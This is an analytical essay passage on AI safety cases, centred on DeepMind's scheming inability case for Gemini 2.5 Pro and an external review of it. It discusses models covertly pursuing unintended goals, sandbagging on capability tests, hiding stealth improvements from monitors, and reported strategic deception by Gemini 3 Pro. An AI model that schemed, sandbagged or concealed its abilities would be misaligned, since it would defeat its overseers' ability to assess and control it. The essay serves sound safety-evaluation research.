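
Bloomfield and Rushby require a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning secure against any new information. Read literally, this requirement rules out every safety case, because there may always be doubts that nobody knows about. Rushby has conceded that, more realistically, indefeasible means that "we cannot imagine any" new information that would matter.

The concession makes the standard achievable, but meeting it now depends on whether the people involved can imagine such information, rather than on whether it exists. Nobody working on the Nimrod's safety case listed an overflow from the refueling valve. If they could not imagine it, their ignorance would have helped them meet the standard. Bloomfield and Rushby also call indefeasibility the "stopping criterion" for writing and reviewing a case, so a team with less imagination can stop sooner.

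Rushby could reply that only a serious effort counts. Assurance 2.0 does require developers to generate doubts deliberately, and reviewers to probe for more. But then the reason to believe the claim is the quality of that effort, so the developer needs to show who searched, what they knew and what they would probably have caught. Their running out of ideas adds no further support. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to agreeing when they say that people may be less than fully confident even in an indefeasible claim, because their judgment may rest on a hazard analysis, which "can never be declared perfect".

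The procedure for residual doubts does not fill the gap. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these doubts by risk, which is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. The developer must eliminate or reduce any "significant" doubt. It may accept "minor" doubts if there are few enough, so ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. "Negligible" doubts are harmless even in large numbers. For example, a system might be built to survive two faults, and its developer may believe from experience that more than two are very unlikely. The developer can estimate the likelihood of more than two faults, work out what would happen if they occurred and decide whether to accept the risk.

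Nobody can assess the risk from a defeater they have not identified. A developer could add a general entry for defeaters it may have missed, which Bloomfield and Rushby's notation allows, but it would have to grade that entry without knowing what harm those defeaters might allow. If it assumes the worst, which for frontier AI may be a catastrophe, the doubt is significant unless P(U) is tiny, and the developer would have to keep working to reduce it rather than accept it. If it leaves the entry out, its total for residual risk will be too low.

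### Can anyone calculate the answer?

Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for 95% confidence in a safety case fragment with seven parts, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part. This assumes that the conclusion depends on all seven parts and that the developer is equally confident in each. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding up the doubts instead is more cautious and does not require independence, but it gives almost the same figure, because a total doubt of 5% split equally among seven parts is about 0.7% each.

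If one of the seven parts is the claim that the list of defeaters is complete, then P(U) must be no more than about 0.7%. In the earlier illustration, where P(U) began at 30%, a search that found nothing would reduce it to 0.7% only if the searchers had about a 98% chance of catching a defeater that existed. Even if the other six parts were certain, leaving the whole 5% of doubt for completeness, that chance would have to be about 88%.

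Such calculations give very pessimistic results for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a tree four levels deep, in which every claim rests on four others and each item at the bottom has 99% confidence. Confidence in the top claim is then below 10%. They think the method underestimates confidence in well-built systems, partly because it ignores features such as backup components. They use the numbers mainly to find the weak parts of an argument.

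Other methods can err in the opposite direction. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve ways of calculating confidence and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. One technique can hide strongly negative evidence about one hazard when the argument lists many others. In an example with 21 hazards, such evidence about one of them lowered the calculated support for the safety claim only from 0.80 to 0.77 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway described nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what was known about it, the support fell to 0.08.

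In another example, Graydon and Holloway examine a technique that includes the analyst's confidence that the team has identified all the hazards. When they cut that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to about 86%. Someone who is almost certain that the list of hazards is incomplete should not be 86% sure of safety based on an argument that works through that list.

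Graydon and Holloway conclude that the evidence for these techniques is too weak to justify relying on them when deciding whether to deploy a critical system. The same caution applies to any figure for P(U) or a catch rate, since both have to be estimated. But the inequality holds whatever the figures are, and it explains the error in the last example, where the technique let strong evidence about known hazards offset doubt about unknown ones. A developer can avoid this error by stating its confidence in completeness separately, along with the evidence that its searchers would have found anything missing.

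## Can all the defeaters be found for a new kind of system whose abilities are growing?

Engineers who list the ways an aircraft can fail can draw on a long record of past failures. Investigators publish the causes of accidents, and engineers add them to their lists. The Nimrod shows that such lists can still have gaps, but somebody has already thought of much of what belongs on them. Frontier AI developers have far less to draw on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's scenarios for harm from automated AI research as "abstract, uncertain, and novel". DeepMind has no historical data on them, so it does not try to calculate the risk.

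An aircraft also has a limited job, while a general-purpose model may write software for one customer and give legal advice to another, using different tools for each. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to borrow more from older industries, but concede that it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should look for. For example, they ask whether giving a model the wrong goal is always a hazardous event, or only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

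AI models are also harder to test. A load test on a wing measures the strength that engineers care about, while a test of an AI model records what the model did on one task under one set of instructions. If the model succeeds, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the prompts may also have been weak or the model may have been sandbagging.

Finally, an inability argument depends on the system lacking certain abilities, some of which AI developers are working to add. This differs from metal fatigue, which weakens an aircraft over time without the manufacturer trying to speed it up.

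### DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend, and applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. They conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm because it lacks at least one of these abilities.

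This reasoning is valid, so any doubt has to concern the premises. DeepMind argues that the model would need stealth because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, and a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. To show that the model lacks the abilities, DeepMind reports results from five stealth tests and eleven tests of situational awareness. In one of the eleven, called Max Tokens, the task requires more text than a setting allows the model to produce at a time. The model passes only if it finds and changes the setting.

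The argument needs only one of the two inabilities, so it still holds if DeepMind is wrong about the other. Suppose there is a 5% chance, for each ability, that DeepMind has wrongly ruled it out. The chance of both errors is 0.25% (5% × 5%) if they are independent, but could be as high as 5% if one mistake could cause both. Sandbagging could cause both errors because it could affect both sets of tests, and DeepMind lists it as a doubt about both inabilities.

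### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, and Bloomfield also co-wrote the paper. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Later, two members each took one branch of the argument and then criticized each other's work.

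DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. They name this as one difference from the closest comparable work that they know of, in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. With closer contact, they could have asked for missing material instead of reconstructing it themselves.

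The reviewers found that the top-level claim was wider than the argument. DeepMind claims that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but argues only about harm through scheming in an "internal deployment". That term might mean DeepMind alone or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A misaligned model might also do harm without hiding anything, and one of the papers that DeepMind cites on the need for situational awareness discusses alignment failures that do not require it. The reviewers' understanding is that DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

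That assumption relies heavily on the comparison with employees. DeepMind labels the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They then looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. Neither failure involved exceptional skill at concealment.

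The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion because DeepMind had not given one. Knight Capital's loss is below that threshold and CrowdStrike's is above it. DeepMind could reply that it meant something worse, since its researchers have elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity". It could also say that both failures were accidents, while its comparison was about sabotage, but this reply is weak because a deliberate change could do as much damage as a careless one. The counterexamples only remove support for the top-level claim and do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

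The reviewers also asked whether the test results were more likely if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tasks like those in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in deployment. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests depend on the same step, changing a settings file. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The tests also mainly covered the model alone, while a deployed system has tools, memory and instructions that may make it more capable. The reviewers gave no numerical estimates for these judgments because they considered the inputs too subjective.

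### Counter-cases

The reviewers built their main objections into three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case's claim is false or, as in all three here, unjustified. The first argument is that DeepMind's tests can't establish that the two abilities are absent. The second is that DeepMind has not shown that human oversight will work, partly because AI systems can produce more than people can realistically review. The third is that tests of a finished product can't justify deployment without evidence about the organization that built it.

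Unlike a bare list of defeaters, a counter-case has to connect each doubt to the conclusion, so a reader can see which ones would change the decision. This helps because critics can nearly always find flaws in a safety case. But a counter-case can also rely on an objection that applies to every model. In the first counter-case, the reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that nobody can demonstrate this just by observing a system's behavior in tests. If that is the standard, every frontier model fails it, and the result doesn't help a decision-maker tell which models are more dangerous.

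### Ten more defeaters

An appendix to the review lists 20 defeaters and marks ten of them as already noted by DeepMind. The other ten are not equally new. One is that DeepMind set a pass mark arbitrarily, but the review elsewhere quotes the company calling its own thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Two others make nearly the same point, that a deployment may give the model information it would otherwise have to work out. Still, one sound addition is enough to show that DeepMind's list was incomplete, and the gap between DeepMind's claim and its argument is a sound addition.

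No such discovery could show that the reviewers' list is complete, and there is evidence that it isn't. At the end of the project, the reviewers reread the doubts from their first reading and found several significant ones that they might have developed with more time. At least two are not among the 20. One is that DeepMind considers whether a model can scheme but not how inclined it is to scheme. Another is that DeepMind treats this ability as something a model either has or lacks, though a model may have it in part.

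The overlap between two searches might show how many defeaters are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose that two teams search a safety case separately. The first finds 12 defeaters, and the second finds ten, including six that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all the defeaters, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are still missing by this estimate.

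The DeepMind review can't provide such an estimate. The reviewers had read the company's ten defeaters, so the overlap doesn't show how many they would have found on their own. The doubts each reviewer had on a separate first reading would have suited the method better, but the paper describes them only for the team as a whole. Even with each reviewer's doubts listed separately, the estimate would be too low if some defeaters are hard for everyone to see, which is likely with a new kind of system.

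### From a research paper to a risk assessment

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its argument, its tests and ten reasons to doubt its own conclusion, which made this criticism possible. It may never have used the case to justify a release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind called its approach to misalignment exploratory in its safety framework, and the reviewers could not tell which role the case had played. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, although a research paper can reasonably end with a list of open doubts.

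By November 2025, though, Google DeepMind was using the argument in a risk assessment. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved three of eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The company had no explicit criteria for accepting risk in this area. Once testers have seen a model deceive, its developer can't rely much on the model's inclinations as evidence of safety, and has to rely more on the claim that it is unable to do serious damage.

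Part of that inability soon began to disappear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, reports a success rate of almost 100% on three situational-awareness challenges, including Max Tokens, that no other model had solved consistently. The model's results on the other situational-awareness challenges were inconsistent, and it did about as well as its predecessor on stealth, so it stayed below the company's alert threshold. The inconsistency suggests that the eleven tests may be less alike than the reviewers thought, since if they were alike, a model that had learned one trick should have passed most of them. Newer models have followed, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

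If a later model has basic situational awareness, the argument depends only on the model's lack of stealth ability. In the earlier illustration, the chance of error would rise from 0.25% to 5%, even though the evidence about stealth had not changed. DeepMind is unlikely to hold these abilities back, because they make its products more useful. An agent that understands its situation needs less help, and the planning and creativity that stealth requires are also useful for ordinary work.

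### When should a safety case expire?

DeepMind limited its original case to Gemini 2.5 Pro's "immediate successors" within four months. The review took three months and came out almost a year after the case. If reviews remain this slow, many will arrive after the developer has moved on to another model.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that four months is an informal limit, not tied to anything measurable. It asks developers to state what would end a case's validity, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a wider deployment, and to monitor for it. DeepMind instead relies on a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. This forecast about the pace of progress needs its own evidence.

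Google has added some of what the reviewers want. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, it reassesses a new version of a model if meaningful new abilities could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It may also revise a safety case after release based on what it learns from incidents. If tests suggest that progress is too fast for the safety buffer, it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It may also adjust the threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Adjusting the threshold then may be right if a test was too easy, but a company that wants to release the model has a motive to reach that judgment.

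The same framework has a new "Tracked Capability Level" for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from internal use, and may consider the model's inclinations as well as its abilities. This partly addresses a doubt the reviewers raised but did not develop. But Google does not tie the level to a particular test or score, and a model reaches it when the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. In November 2025, DeepMind used almost the same description for a Critical level. The type of level matters because a model at a Tracked level needs only a risk assessment, not a safety case.

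Expiry conditions limit how long people rely on an argument with a missing defeater. They work only if the developer can measure the change that should end the case. Stealth is especially hard to monitor this way because a model that became good enough at it could hide the improvement. Situational awareness may give an earlier warning, and results like the three challenges that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved could trigger a review before the model reaches an alert threshold.

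### Searching more systematically

Leveson's method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), makes the search depend less on what analysts happen to think of. They first agree on the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, such as approving a change or shutting down a model, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it when it shouldn't be taken, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon. Early work applying STPA to AI suggests that it can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis misses.

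The reviewers recommend that developers supply diagrams of this type. DeepMind had not published one, so the reviewers drew their own, with eleven components, including the system's human reviewers, tools and safety monitors. They say DeepMind tested only the AI model itself. The diagram makes it obvious that the other ten components have no test results, which is easy to miss in a list of doubts about the tests.

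STPA can be thorough only about the losses and components that the analysts include. The analysts also need to know what each component can do. Engineers usually know this for a valve, but what a frontier model can do is the point in dispute, and it may change with the next version.

### Evidence about the developer

In the third counter-case, a reviewer would want evidence about the company, such as whether the released version is the one that evaluators tested, whether anyone has the authority to stop a release, and whether staff can report problems without blame. Sandbagging can spoil a test of a model's abilities, but it doesn't affect whether the company gave someone a veto. This evidence also helps a reviewer judge the people who searched for defeaters, and therefore how likely they are to have missed one. However, aviation took decades to learn which practices go with safe aircraft,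 and frontier AI has no comparable record.

Feakins and colleagues would build this evidence over the system's whole life. Developers would identify hazards early, record them in a hazard log along with the actions taken, and name someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The researchers' example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe, and supports it by showing how a developer could control two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, during development, at deployment and afterward.

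A developer that starts early has more ways to respond to a doubt because it can still change how it trains the model. But controlling two hazards supports the top-level claim only if no other hazard could lead to catastrophe, so the argument still depends on the completeness premise. Keeping a log also does not guarantee that anyone will act on what it records, as the Nimrod's log showed.

### Testing the decision-maker

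Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, focus on the person who decides whether to deploy. Two of them had worked on the external review. They worry that companies in a hurry will use AI to write safety cases that look coherent but that nobody understands. They propose a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small assurance case that the decision-maker understands enough to decide. It would list what the person does not understand and give evidence that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it.

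They tried the method on a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Working through the method led them to change the system and its safety argument. They also designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so they don't yet know whether people who pass would make better decisions.

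Of the five abilities, prediction seems the most useful for revealing missing defeaters. People can explain an argument well and still overlook the same things as its author. But if they write down how the next model will perform and are badly wrong, they learn that they are missing something, even if they can't yet say what. A developer could make such predictions for every test in its safety case. If DeepMind had published a forecast for each of the eleven situational-awareness challenges before testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, outsiders would know whether the model's near-perfect scores on three of them surprised DeepMind.
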